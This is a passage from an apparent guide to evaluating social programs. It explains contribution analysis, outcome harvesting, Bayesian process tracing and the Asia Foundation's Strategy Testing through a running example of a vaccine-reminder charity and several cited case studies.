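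The charity should also write down exceptions to the rule in advance. For example, if parents report that strangers are using the messages to sell fake vaccines, the charity should not wait until October 15 to act. It should also be able to replace a question that events have made pointless, as long as it does so before seeing the answer. OMB's move from four-year to yearly plans makes such changes easier, but it also makes it easier to drop a question when an unwelcome answer is about to come in.

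Fixed questions suit the reminder program because its staff know what they are delivering and what results to expect. A team that is still working out what its program will be gains less from them, and may do better with an evaluator who works alongside it and looks for unexpected results.

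## Gathering evidence on causal claims: contribution analysis and outcome harvesting

The reminder charity can choose by lot which families get its text messages, but it can't do this with some of its other work. Suppose it has also spent a year lobbying the health ministry to keep clinics stocked with vaccine. In January it sent the ministry a report on how often rural clinics run out, and in July the ministry ordered monthly deliveries to 40 clinics. There is only one ministry, so the charity has no comparison group. Other events in the same months could also have prompted the order: a measles outbreak in the next district, the arrival of a new minister, and pressure from a foreign donor for better supply.

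Evaluators often use contribution analysis or outcome harvesting in cases like this. In contribution analysis, they build a theory of how the change came about and collect evidence for and against each link, including evidence for rival explanations. In outcome harvesting, they first collect changes that people have noticed, then work backward to determine whether and how the program contributed.

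### The six steps of contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, introduced contribution analysis in 1999. At first Mayne mainly wanted to make routine monitoring data more useful to decision-makers, according to Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*. By the time of Mayne (2008), in *Contribution analysis*, it was a way to study cause and effect when it is "not practical to design an experiment". The charity would go through six steps:

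1. **Set out the causal question.** "Did our lobbying succeed?" is too vague. The charity asks whether its report helped bring about the July order, and how.
2. **Write the theory, with its risks and rivals.** Officials read the report, its figures convince them that shortages are common, they take the problem to the minister, and the minister signs an order. The rivals are the outbreak, the new minister and the donor.
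3. **Gather the evidence that already exists.** This includes letters, minutes of meetings, the ministry's budget and the clinics' stock records.
4. **Assemble the story and look for weak points.** The charity has a receipt for the report and a copy of the order, but nothing to show that anyone read the report in between.
5. **Seek more evidence where the story is weak.** The charity asks for earlier drafts of the order and interviews a finance official who has never worked with it.
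6. **Revise the story.** The minutes show that the outbreak put vaccine shortages on the agenda in April. The first draft of the order then copies the charity's list of the 40 worst-supplied clinics, errors included.

The evidence suggests that the outbreak alerted officials, who then used the charity's report to decide where to send the vaccine. The charity had thought that the report alerted them. It should now keep its list of clinics up to date for the next time the ministry needs one, and spend less on trying to get the ministry's attention.

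Evaluators usually repeat the last three steps several times. *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (Ton, Mayne and colleagues, 2019) points out that they can discard some rival explanations quickly by checking dates. If the donor first asked for monthly deliveries in August, its request can't explain an order signed in July. The charity's own explanation has to pass the same check. Other evidence is harder to weigh, and some evaluators assess it with formal tests borrowed from process tracing and Bayesian updating.

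The work is slow, and Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced practitioners who say they cannot promise to analyze more than a few causal questions rigorously.

### What a contribution claim asserts

*An evaluation of programmatic assessment across health professions education using contribution analysis* (Jamieson, Palermo and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions that Mayne set for a credible claim. The theory of change must be plausible, the program must have carried out its activities as planned, the evidence must support the theory, and the evaluator must have examined other influences and either shown that they mattered little or acknowledged how much they contributed. An evaluator who can show all four may conclude that the program probably contributed to the result.

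"Helped" has a fairly exact meaning here. Mayne drew on the philosopher J. L. Mackie, for whom a cause is often one part of a combination. The combination was enough to produce the effect, but only with that part included, and a different combination could also have produced it. In the charity's case, the combination is an outbreak, officials willing to act and a list of clinics.

The claim can therefore be true even if the charity didn't change the policy by itself, and even if the policy would have changed without it. Suppose the donor had already made monthly deliveries a condition of a grant due in September. The charity's report would then only have got vaccine to the clinics two months earlier. Anyone deciding whether to pay for more lobbying needs to know that, so the charity should estimate what would have happened without its report, even if only roughly.

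### A campaign on infant formula in seven countries

*Contribution of the Alive & Thrive–UNICEF advocacy efforts* (Michaud‐Létourneau, Gayard and Pelletier, 2019) applied contribution analysis to a campaign by UNICEF and Alive & Thrive, a nutrition initiative funded by the Gates Foundation and the governments of Canada and Ireland. The campaign pressed seven Southeast Asian governments to restrict the marketing of infant formula, in line with an international code from 1981.

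The evaluators followed the campaign for 22 months. The lead researcher traveled with Alive & Thrive's staff, and together they met 98 people from governments, UNICEF, research institutions and charities. The researchers interviewed 28 people in depth and used program documents to draw up a timeline for each country.

The initial theory, drawn from Alive & Thrive's earlier work in Vietnam, was that advocates would gather evidence, write simple messages, form partnerships and build consensus. Officials would then understand the problem and want to act, their governments would make progress on policy, and infants would be better protected. The final story has five claims. Two are that the campaign directly put the code on people's agendas and created a "strategic group" of officials and outside organizations. The other three are that it indirectly kept the code on the agenda, supported governments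 through a set of critical tasks, and drew in people from beyond the health sector.

The researchers had progress to explain. Thailand passed a law in 2017 with more than 90 percent of the vote. In Vietnam, a ministry proposed narrowing the advertising ban from products for children up to 24 months old to products for those up to 12 months old. Advocates organized against the proposal, and the government left the law unchanged. The researchers recorded no major outcome in Timor-Leste.

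They revised the theory in two main ways. First, they replaced the single box for policy progress with a series of tasks, from drafting a law to enforcing it. Second, they concluded that advocates have to keep an issue on the agenda at every stage. One reason is that governments change, and advocates have to start again with the new officials. Another is that the formula industry worked against the code in all seven countries.

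This is useful to anyone planning a similar campaign, but it is weaker evidence that this campaign made the difference. Alive & Thrive's staff had chosen most of the participants. To validate their findings, the researchers showed them to some interviewees and some of the most engaged advocates, many of whom had reason to like the findings. The researchers tried a published framework for weighing rival explanations and found it hard to apply across seven countries. Most of the outside influences they list are obstacles to the campaign, not other possible causes of its success.

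The researchers credit Alive & Thrive, UNICEF and their partners with changes that include Cambodia's oversight board and Myanmar's marketing order. Both date from 2014, the year this phase of the campaign began, so the timing needs explaining. UNICEF had worked with these governments for years and may well have helped, but a skeptic would want evidence of how it did so.

The researchers count the final theory's fit with each of the seven countries as a strength, but they built the theory from data on all seven, so it was likely to fit. Checking it against data from an eighth country would be a better test.

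### Outcome harvesting

Ricardo Wilson-Grau, an evaluation consultant, developed outcome harvesting with colleagues. *Outcome Harvesting* (Wilson-Grau and Britt, 2012), a guide for the Ford Foundation's office in Cairo, describes the method. Outcome Harvesting's *About OH* defines "outcome" narrowly as a change in what a person, group or institution does, including its relationships, policies and practices. A father starting to bring his daughter to the clinic and a ministry adopting a new delivery schedule are both outcomes in this sense, but the daughter's immunity to measles is not.

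The method also has six steps. First, the charity and the evaluator (the "harvester") agree on what the findings are for, such as deciding what to fund next year besides text messages. Second, the harvester reads field reports, asks people what they have seen anyone do differently, and drafts a short description of each change and of the charity's part in it. Third, the harvester goes back to those people to make the descriptions more precise. A first draft might read "nurses are more committed", which nobody could check. After two rounds of questions it might read:

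> Since May, the nurses at the hill clinic have opened it on every advertised day. Last year they opened it on about half of them. Parents had shown them the charity's messages, and they expected a crowd.

Fourth, the harvester checks some of the descriptions with outsiders. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting* recommends knowledgeable, authoritative and independent sources. The clinic's vaccine register would show which days it opened. The nurses' supervisor, who works for the ministry, could say whether they were responding to the messages or to a new attendance rule. Fifth, the harvester looks for patterns across all the descriptions. Sixth, the harvester helps the charity use the findings.

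A harvester can find an effect like this one, which the charity's theory did not predict, because they start by asking what has changed, not whether parents now remember their appointments. They can also find harm this way. For example, some village health volunteers may have stopped visiting families because they assumed the messages had replaced them. But the harvester will only hear about changes that somebody noticed and is willing to mention.

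Evaluators in Singapore used outcome harvesting to study the country's Primary Care Networks, groups of doctors' clinics that treat people with chronic diseases. They explain in *Evaluating the Effects of Capacity Building Initiatives and Primary Care Networks* (2023) that the program had kept changing, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison didn't suit it, and that nobody could predict its results. The evaluators read the program's documents and held seven sessions with network leaders and program managers. They gave negative changes the same weight as positive ones. They counted an outcome only if it was linked to the program's intermediate results and network members had achieved it themselves.

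That last rule is useful because it stops a program from counting its own training sessions as outcomes. But the rule about links to the program leaves out improvements that had nothing to do with the program, so the harvest can't show how much the clinics would have improved anyway.

An organization can also harvest outcomes while a program is running. In Ethiopia, evaluators of a youth program on sexual and reproductive health kept a logbook of outcomes from the start and held a workshop halfway through, as they describe in *Empowering Youth Through Evidence* (2025). A logbook partly protects against hindsight, because people write down changes before they know which ones will look good in the final report.

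ICFW, a child welfare institute in Milwaukee, used an outcome harvest to monitor its work and plan its strategy. Its *Outcome Harvesting Overview* (2020) reports that the findings challenged the team's assumptions about which past activities had contributed to the outcome and which had not. ICFW did not present the exercise as a formal evaluation, and the team's new view isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, organizations should want this sort of correction from the method.

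### Confirmation bias

Both methods rely heavily on judgment, often by people who hope for a particular answer. Contribution analysis has the additional problem, which its defenders consider a strength, that evaluators revise the theory as they work. When the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group presented new guidance on the method in 2026, it explained that evaluators go back and forth between the theory, the evidence and the alternatives until the theory explains what happened, rather than testing the initial theory as a hypothesis.

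Adjusting the theory after every finding is a sensible way to find an explanation but a poor way to test one, because the final version will fit all the findings whether or not it is true. The remedy is to report which links of the first version failed, then check the revised version against evidence that wasn't used to revise it. For example, the charity could predict that the ministry will use its list again the next time deliveries expand.

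Defenders of contribution analysis have answered the broader charge of bias. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), Mayne argued that a robust theory of change helps avoid bias and that stakeholders' opinions about a program's contribution are not central to the claim. Delahais, in *Contribution analysis*, adds that evaluators are less likely to overestimate a program's role if they start from the change and look for all its causes than if they start from the program and look for its effects. Delahais also says the aim is to reduce uncertainty, not to prove an effect.

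These answers are good when evaluators do what they describe. Delahais gives the example of a foundation that funds life science research and knew from the start that the researchers were the main cause of their results. The evaluation identified eight ways the foundation contributed, such as giving projects credibility that attracted other funders, and found that the foundation made more difference to research teams than to institutions. A foundation can use that finding to decide where its money should go.

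Many evaluations fall short of this standard, though it is hard to say how many. Nielsen and Lemire repeat another scholar's suggestion that some work is contribution analysis in name only, and propose quality standards for the field. The World Bank group reviewed its own evaluations and found that they used the method too rarely or inconsistently. In *The Use of Contribution Analysis in Evaluating Health Interventions*, Buetti, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2024) searched 15 databases and found only seven relevant health studies, whose reporting varied.

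### Selective harvesting and interested informants

A harvest lists only changes, so it can mislead even if every item in it is true. For example, a list of four clinics that open on time leaves out what happened at the other 36. The charity should therefore record how many places it asked about and what it heard from those where nothing had changed.

The charity should also choose at random which outcomes to check. Suppose it has harvested 40 outcomes, and eight of them are wrong. If it checks ten at random, there is about a 92 percent chance that the sample will include at least one of the wrong ones. If staff pick the ten they feel surest about, the sample may include none, and the charity will then trust the other 30 more than it should.

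The people who supply the information may benefit if a program is judged a success, and in some harvests they also collect it. Changing the Way We Care's *CTWWC Outcome Harvesting Report* (2025), which covers an international program to reform the care of children, thanks 13 monitoring staff at Catholic Relief Services, a charity that helped run the program. Two outside consultants led the initial training and design. Staff know where to look and can act on what they find, but they are poor judges of how much their own work contributed to the outcomes.

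Practitioners' main safeguard is to ask third parties, whom they call "substantiators", to confirm both the change and the program's part in it. A tool from Outcome Harvesting (2025) says this is meant to maintain rigor and avoid bias. But people who know enough to confirm a contribution have often worked with the program, and may hope to do so again. A ministry official might credit the program out of politeness, or deny its influence to avoid looking easily led. It helps to ask officials what led to a decision before mentioning the program, and to give more weight to documents written before anyone planned an evaluation.

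### The missing effect size

Neither method normally shows how large an effect was. Suppose that reminders help only where clinics open on the advertised days, and that regular opening helps only where parents get reminders. Here is how many of 1,000 infants would come on time:

| | Clinic often closed | Clinic open on advertised days |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 500 | 500 |
| Messages | 500 | 700 |

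The messages and the opening hours together bring in 200 more infants. The charity could claim all 200, since none of them would have come without its messages. The ministry could claim the same 200, and a donor who added up the two reports would count 400. Ton and colleagues describe this problem in investment funds, where each partner can logically claim everything or nothing and no objective method can divide the total between them.

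They do think that evaluators can sometimes estimate a plausible range for a program's effect. In a program to support private businesses in Ethiopia, evaluators surveyed firms and compared the profits of supported and unsupported ones. They made a second estimate from what supported firms said about the program's influence. They then used case studies to check whether the improved services would have appeared anyway, and found a real benefit in only some sectors. To get low and high estimates of new jobs, they put the range into a model of the Ethiopian economy. The evaluators could not rule out that the program had picked firms that were already doing better. The most convincing part of the range also came from a comparison group, which contribution analysis is supposed to make unnecessary.

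### When a randomized trial is better

A randomized trial is the better choice when an organization can give a program to some of many similar people or places, measure the result before it has to decide, and keep the two groups from affecting each other much. It is especially valuable when the decision depends on the size of the effect. The charity couldn't apply its threshold of 4 percentage points if an evaluator could say only that the messages had "made a contribution". If the charity assigned both messages and opening hours by lot, it could also fill in all four cells of the table above. It still couldn't divide credit for the 200 infants between itself and the ministry, but it would know to send messages only where the clinic opens reliably.

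A trial is much less useful when there are few units to assign, and impossible when there is only one, such as a single ministry. Suppose Alive & Thrive had picked four of its seven countries at random and worked only in those. If three of the seven then passed laws, and all three were among the four chosen, the campaign would look effective, but there would be an 11 percent chance of that result even if it had no influence (4 of the 35 ways to choose four countries from seven).

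Ton (2024), in *CDI@10*, goes further and calls for contribution analysis to replace impact evaluation. That seems too strong for a program like the reminders, where a trial is cheap and interviews with grateful parents would not show whether they would have come without a reminder. The charity would do better to use a trial for the messages, contribution analysis for its lobbying, and a short outcome harvest every few months to look for effects it didn't think to measure.

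## How far a finding should change confidence in the theory

A finding favors a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. The ministry's draft order repeated the charity's list of clinics, errors included. This was good evidence that officials had used the charity's report, because the same errors would be very surprising if the theory were false. A thank-you letter would also have fit the theory, but it would have been much weaker evidence, because ministries send such letters even for reports nobody has read.

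### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is

odds after the finding = odds before × (probability of the finding if the theory is true / probability of the finding if the theory is false)

The odds are the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.8 means odds of 4. The fraction in parentheses is called the likelihood ratio. Confidence should rise if the ratio is above 1, fall if it is below 1, and stay the same if it is exactly 1, however striking the finding seems.

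Suppose the charity's staff see a 0.5 chance that link 3 holds (parents miss appointments mainly because they forget). If parents forget, some should remember and come a week or two later, so the clinic's register should show a small but steady number of late arrivals. Staff put the probability of finding this at 0.95 if the link holds and still at 0.6 if it doesn't, because families also come late when a road floods or a parent can't leave work.

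- **They find late arrivals.** The odds become 1 × 0.95 / 0.6 ≈ 1.58, which is a probability of about 0.61.
- **They read the whole register and find none.** The odds become 1 × 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, which is a probability of about 0.11.

If the other four links are still independent and at 0.8 each, the chance that the whole chain holds rises from 0.20 to 0.25 in the first case and falls to 0.05 in the second.

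The likely result raises confidence a little, to 0.61, and the unlikely one lowers it a lot, to 0.11. Weighted by how likely they are, the two average out to the 0.5 that staff started with (0.775 × 0.61 + 0.225 × 0.11). The weighted average equals the starting confidence in any search, so if staff think that every possible result would support their theory, they have made a mistake in the probabilities.

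The fall to 0.11 also depends on a thorough search. If a staff member only skims the register and would miss a pattern of late arrivals half the time, the probabilities of finding one drop to 0.475 and 0.3, and finding nothing lowers confidence only to 0.43.

### The four tests of process tracing

Process tracing, long used in political science, explains a single case by looking for the traces that each possible explanation would have left. Its users often sort evidence into four tests named by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. The register search is a hoop test, which the theory must pass to survive but which many false theories would pass too. In a smoking-gun test, finding the evidence nearly confirms the theory, but not finding it does little to weaken the theory, because a true theory often leaves no such evidence.

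Each test amounts to a pair of probabilities. Here are invented examples for the charity's claim that officials used its report, starting from a confidence of 0.5:

| Test | Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | The ministry has the report on file | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | The draft order copies the report's errors | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
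| Doubly decisive | Full minutes of the drafting meeting name the report as the source of the list | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Straw in the wind | The ministry sends a thank-you letter | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* uses the plainer terms "need to find" and "love to find" for the first two kinds of evidence. In one of the bank's own cases, evaluators wanted to know whether the bank's ideas had shaped a country's reforms. The head of state had cited the bank in an official speech to justify a change of policy, and had described some of the problems the bank had identified. The evaluators had not expected this and took it as strong confirmation. They never managed to interview the officials who advised the head of state. The lack of interviews should not lower confidence much, but hearing from an adviser that nobody had read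 the report should.

In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue that the four labels are unnecessary, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree and evaluators can estimate the probabilities directly. They also warn against comparing a theory only with the claim that it is false. Suppose the police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is quite likely to be there if A's bitter ex-spouse committed the murder and framed A, but unlikely to be there if the killer was a stranger. Nobody can therefore say how likely the glove is if A is innocent without first deciding who else might be guilty.

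The charity's figure of 0.6 hides the same problem. Suppose the two rivals to forgetting are distance and fear of side effects, each with a probability of 0.25. Late arrivals are likely if distance is the problem (0.8), because families wait for a ride, and less likely if it is fear (0.4). The average is 0.6, as before, but the charity now learns more from the register:

| Main reason for missed appointments | Before | Late arrivals found | None found |
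|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Distance | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Fear of side effects | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

An empty search would count against reminders, and it would also suggest that a mobile clinic is the wrong replacement.

### Two reports from one source

Suppose a nurse tells the charity that parents forget their appointments, and a week later a district health report gives the same explanation. Staff think each statement has a probability of 0.8 if link 3 holds and 0.2 if it doesn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4. They multiply the two ratios to get 16 and raise their confidence in link 3 from 0.5 to 0.94.

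The charity then learns that the report's only source was that nurse. Once the nurse had given an opinion, the report would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so the report's likelihood ratio is 1 and the charity's confidence should be 0.80. If five reports had repeated the nurse's opinion and the charity had counted just those five, treating them as independent, its confidence would have reached 0.999 based on one person's opinion.

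The general rule is to estimate the probability of each new finding given the earlier ones. This is hard when sources overlap only partly, as when two colleagues discuss their answers before an interview. For such cases, Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, a guide for the Swedish government's aid evaluation group, suggests halving the gap between the second finding's two probabilities, then multiplying as usual. The report's 0.8 and 0.2 would become 0.65 and 0.35, and the charity's confidence would be 0.88. This is only a rule of thumb, and 0.88 is still too high if the report simply copied the nurse, so it is better to ask each source how they know.

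Weak findings that really are independent can add up to a strong case. In one Brazilian cattle region, Befani and a colleague tested whether agreements that stopped slaughterhouses from buying cattle from deforesters had reduced deforestation by large ranchers. They had four findings:

| Finding | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the major slaughterhouses signed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
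| Several ranchers said they could not go on as before | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Slaughterhouses spent over $1 million on tracking their suppliers | 0.77 | 0.20 | 3.9 |
| Ranchers' representatives turned from hostile to cooperative between two public meetings a month apart | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 |

The product is 28, which raises a confidence of 0.5 to 0.97. The evaluators argued that the findings were independent because signing can be a formality and the two groups of ranchers did not know each other. A skeptic could reply that two of the findings are about slaughterhouses and two about ranchers, so the findings in each pair may not be independent. Counting only the stronger finding in each pair gives 0.92, so the dispute matters less here than in the nurse example.

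### Contribution tracing in Amman

Contribution tracing combines contribution analysis with these tests and Bayes' rule. Befani and Stedman-Bryce coined the name in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (2016) and tried the method on a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana, which Oxfam had already evaluated with ordinary process tracing. The method estimates how confident we can be that a program contributed, but not the size of its effect. Befani and Mayne acknowledge the same limit in an earlier version in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*.

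An evaluation in Jordan shows the method in detail. IIED, a research institute, believed that its toolkit for studying cities in crisis had influenced the municipality of Amman. The evaluators first noticed that the toolkit had come out a month after the city strategy it was supposed to have influenced. On asking further, they learned that a refugee aid organization had used a draft. They then split the claim into three links, started each at 0.5, and assigned these probabilities:

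| Link | Evidence | Probability if true | Probability if false | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers used the draft toolkit to write their interview guides | Copied text in 11 of 15 guides | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.0005 or less | 0.99 or more |
| The guides shaped the research behind a set of recommendations | Researchers last opened the files around the start of fieldwork | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
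| The city put the recommendations into its strategy | About 650 words in common | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.999 |

The third link shows why the ratio of the two probabilities matters more than either one alone. The evaluators thought that even a city that had used the recommendations would have only a one in a hundred chance of copying so much text. But they thought copying was a thousand times more likely than a city writing the same 650 words by coincidence.

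The whole claim can be no more certain than its middle link, and 0.79 may be too high even for that link. The evaluators also looked for text from the interview guides in the recommendations and found none, but the 0.79 doesn't reflect this. If such copying had a probability of 0.3 when the link holds and almost zero when it doesn't, finding none should have lowered their confidence in the link to about 0.72.

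Evaluators can also do this arithmetic before they collect evidence. CARE International's *Avoiding the data trap blog 3* uses it to work out which evidence would raise confidence in a claim the most, so that a team knows what to look for. The team should also list the evidence that would lower its confidence the most, so that it doesn't spend its whole budget looking for evidence that supports the claim.

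### Invented numbers

The evaluators in Amman estimated the 0.75 and 0.2 largely from their own experience of similar fieldwork, and a different team might have chosen 0.6 and 0.4. Fairfield and Charman, who favor the method, concede that numbers in qualitative research involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, argues that Bayesian process tracing, in its current state, introduces more bias than it corrects. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied with a much more positive view of what the method can do for qualitative research.

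Errors in these guesses matter less when the evidence is strong. If the evaluators' probability of a coincidence in the city's strategy was ten times too low, their confidence in that link would still be 0.99. But if the 0.2 for the middle link should have been 0.4, their confidence in it falls from 0.79 to 0.65. Errors also multiply across findings, so a team that slightly overrates each finding can become nearly certain on thin evidence. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise a confidence of 0.5 to 0.98, but if each ratio should have been 1.5, the confidence should be only 0.77.

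The best reply is that evaluators make these judgments anyway. An evaluator who writes that interviews "strongly suggest" an effect has guessed how likely the interviews would be without it, but readers can't see or challenge that guess. Befani points out that evaluators who publish their estimates have to justify them, and Fairfield and Charman think the numbers are most useful for showing exactly where people disagree. Suppose one member of the charity's staff puts the probability of late arrivals without forgetting at 0.6 and another at 0.9. They can check their estimates against the register of a clinic where distance is known to be the main problem. Fairfield and Charman also suggest reporting likelihood ratios alone, so that readers can apply them to their own initial confidence. A reader who gave link 3 only a 0.2 chance would raise that to 0.28 after seeing the late arrivals.

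There is also evidence that people are bad at this without the arithmetic. In an experiment that Befani describes, people drew balls from one of two bags without knowing which. One bag was 70 percent red and the other 30 percent red. After drawing eight red balls and four blue ones, people estimated on average a 0.7 probability that they had the mostly red bag, when the correct probability was 0.97. This is a good argument for using Bayes' rule once the probabilities are known, but it does not help an evaluator who has to guess them.

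When a sponsor wants a theory confirmed, Befani suggests that readers be suspicious of low estimates of a finding's probability, both if the theory is true and if it is false. A low probability if the theory is false makes the finding look like stronger support, and a low probability if it is true gives the team an excuse when it finds nothing.

The World Bank advises evaluators to write "probably" or "very probably" in final reports, and to give numbers only if they can meaningfully quantify the likelihoods. That seems right for readers, who may mistake 0.79 for a measurement, but the team still needs the numbers in its notes. The charity should write down both probabilities before anyone opens the register, and ask someone who doubts the reminders to set the second one. It should then try other plausible values. If any would change the director's decision in October, the charity needs better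 evidence.

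## Holding regular reviews: the Asia Foundation's Strategy Testing

The reminder charity will decide on October 15 whether to keep sending its messages, but it has set no date for deciding whether to keep lobbying. The ministry could change its mind in any month, and the charity's staff may be too busy preparing for the next meeting to ask whether the meetings are achieving anything.

Strategy Testing sets aside time for that question. The Asia Foundation, the nonprofit whose theories Valters studied, developed it for a group of programs that the Australian government began funding in 2012. Most aimed to change government policy, for example on trash collection or electricity. Ladner (2015), in *Strategy Testing*, explains that ordinary monitoring shows how far a program has progressed through its plan, but not whether the plan will achieve anything useful. Ladner thinks ordinary monitoring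 is good enough where people already understand how actions produce results, as in a project to vaccinate more children. The charity's lobbying is therefore a better candidate for Strategy Testing than its messages.

### The procedure

A team first writes a working theory in five parts: the problem, the reasons it persists, the team's strategies, the intermediate outcomes it expects from them, and the ultimate outcome. About four months later it meets to review the theory, usually for a full day, and then meets again every three or four months. Each session has four steps:

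1. **Review the timeline.** Between sessions, staff keep a table of events. They label each one as an external event, a decision, an accomplishment or a roadblock, and note why it matters.
2. **Question each part of the theory.** Have the interests of the main officials changed? Should the team drop a strategy?
3. **Revise the theory.** Staff use tracked changes, so that anyone can see the earlier wording.
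4. **Fill in a form.** For each part of the theory, staff summarize the change, rate its size from 0 (none) to 3 (wholesale), give the reason, and note any consequences for the budget or the work.

The team sends these documents to a regional team, which checks the logic and replies with questions for the next session. Country teams did not have to wait for approval before changing course. *Reflections on Implementing Politically Informed, Searching Programs* (Cole, Ladner and colleagues, 2016) reports that the teams controlled their own work plans and spending, within annual budgets of about A$250,000 to A$750,000. In return, each team had to name an ambitious, concrete outcome and try to reach it within three years.

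Suppose the charity now wants the ministry to extend monthly vaccine deliveries to another 30 clinics. It writes a theory in August and reviews it in December:

| Part | August version | December version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | The 30 clinics often run out of vaccine | No change | |
| Why it persists | The ministry doesn't know which clinics run out | The ministry knows, but can't afford more trucks | A transport official said so, and the ministry's budget request agrees |
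| Strategy | Give the ministry an updated list | Give the finance ministry an estimate of the cost | The list alone achieved nothing |
| Intermediate outcome | Deliveries start by December | The March budget pays for two trucks | The ministry adopted the list in October, but no deliveries followed |
| Ultimate outcome | No clinic is without vaccine for more than a week | No change | |

The charity also notes on the form that it will move $2,000 from surveying clinics to hiring someone who can estimate delivery costs. The charity added the dates in the fourth row itself. The foundation's templates have no separate space for when an outcome should appear, or for findings that would count against the theory.

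### Hydropower in Nepal

Nepal could generate more than 40,000 megawatts of hydropower but had stayed below 1,000 for over two decades. In The Asia Foundation's *Using Better Evidence to Reform Nepal's Hydropower Policy* (2013), staff of the foundation and its local partner, Niti, blamed this partly on policymaking that relied on poor evidence and served a few officials and companies. They believed that government agencies, power companies, unions and community electricity users could agree on a minimum set of reforms if they debated the evidence together.

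The team spent its first round of work taking stock and mapping these groups' interests. By its review in April 2014, it had learned that the government board overseeing projects of more than 500 megawatts was struggling because its role was unclear. The mapping also led it to favor a regulatory commission. The team added the board to its analysis, added advocacy for a commission to its strategies, and rewrote almost all its other strategies around new partners. It also made its intermediate outcomes more specific and added an indicator to its ultimate outcome to track progress.

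The near-total rewrite looks more like a second draft than a correction. The team wrote on its form that the first round was for taking stock and the second for acting, but it did not name any earlier belief that had proved false. The published form also lists no budget consequences, which is surprising for such a large change.

Cole and colleagues describe a later revision. The team had concluded that having a single government agency regulate, operate and own the transmission lines was a critical barrier. It supported a bill to transfer regulation to an independent authority. Then the government suddenly decided to create a new entity to develop and own new lines. That changed the politics of breaking up the agency, so the team reconsidered its solution and changed its advice on the bill. The team revised its plan with good reason, but it was responding to a change in circumstances, not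 to evidence that its theory had been wrong.

### The Ger Area Unit in Ulaanbaatar

In Mongolia's capital, the foundation was trying to improve services such as trash collection. Early on, it spent a lot of time mentoring the Ger Area Unit, a new group of city officials who worked for the mayor in the informal settlements known as ger areas. It presumably believed that a stronger unit would improve services there.

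The mentoring helped the team build relationships at the mayor's office and learn a great deal. But at a quarterly session, after much debate, the team concluded that the work was not leading to the program's ultimate outcome. It cut back the mentoring and limited its support to helping the unit gather information for the mayor. This led to a project to map what communities needed, and Ladner reports that the city then based its budgeting on that evidence.

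This is closer to a theory failure, since the foundation had delivered the mentoring. The decision was also hard because the work was going well in other ways. Without a regular review, a team might have continued it for years.

Ladner does not say what evidence settled the debate, or how long the team had expected the mentoring to take. These details matter because relationships in Ulaanbaatar could take a long time to produce results. Cole and colleagues report that the city shared its contract templates and some useful financial information only after working with the team for a long time. A budget based on better evidence also does not by itself improve trash collection.

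### Experience across ten countries

By August 2015, 16 programs in ten countries had used the method, and the foundation had completed four rounds. Ladner agrees with the common reaction that good staff do all this anyway, and the foundation modeled the method on the habits of one of its program directors in the Philippines. But informal discussions often leave out some of the team, and nobody writes down the decisions.

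Strategy Testing takes staff time, because the people who run a program have to do the reviewing themselves and can't delegate it to a monitoring officer. A team of six that meets for a day three times a year spends 18 person-days in the sessions, not counting paperwork. The regional team also has to read and answer everything. Ladner suspects that this effort is part of why the method works.

**Freedom to change.** Staff can become discouraged if a session exposes a flaw they aren't allowed to fix, so Ladner advises against using Strategy Testing in programs with rigid targets. *The Strategy Testing Workbook* (Nixon, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a decade of use, adds that a donor's official support for flexibility often doesn't reach its embassy staff. Some of the most successful teams relied on one enthusiastic official at the donor and had trouble when that person changed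 jobs. Contracts can also tie a team to a strategy it wants to drop, so the workbook recommends including the staff who handle contracts and budgets.

The managers of a fund that made grants in South Asia stopped using Strategy Testing because they did not expect their design to change. That was sensible, but it can be hard to tell in advance which programs will benefit. A fairly conventional program in Indonesia, for example, was teaching officials to use data on violence. At its first Strategy Testing session, the team realized that officials tend to interpret such data to suit their own interests, and it began also working through informal networks.

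Many teams invite a "critical friend" to facilitate, someone who knows the program well but doesn't run it. This person can ask why the team believes what it does, which is awkward for a junior employee to ask a manager. But Nixon and colleagues write that managers often find it difficult to get the hard questions asked even with a critical friend in the room.

They also describe sessions that turned into progress updates for the donor. Some teams met without a clear theory to review, or with one so complicated that they did not understand it. Many filled their timelines with their own achievements and had trouble identifying the outside events that mattered. To avoid this, the workbook advises teams to:

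- write a short working theory for each line of work, and plan only three to six months ahead;
- record what each event means for the program as well as what happened;
- agree with the donor on clear "stop/go points";
- write down each decision with its reasons, and set the date of the next session before leaving;
- meet at once if something important happens in between.

The stop/go points are the most useful item for testing a theory, because they are decision points in the sense used earlier.

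### Christian Aid Ireland's version

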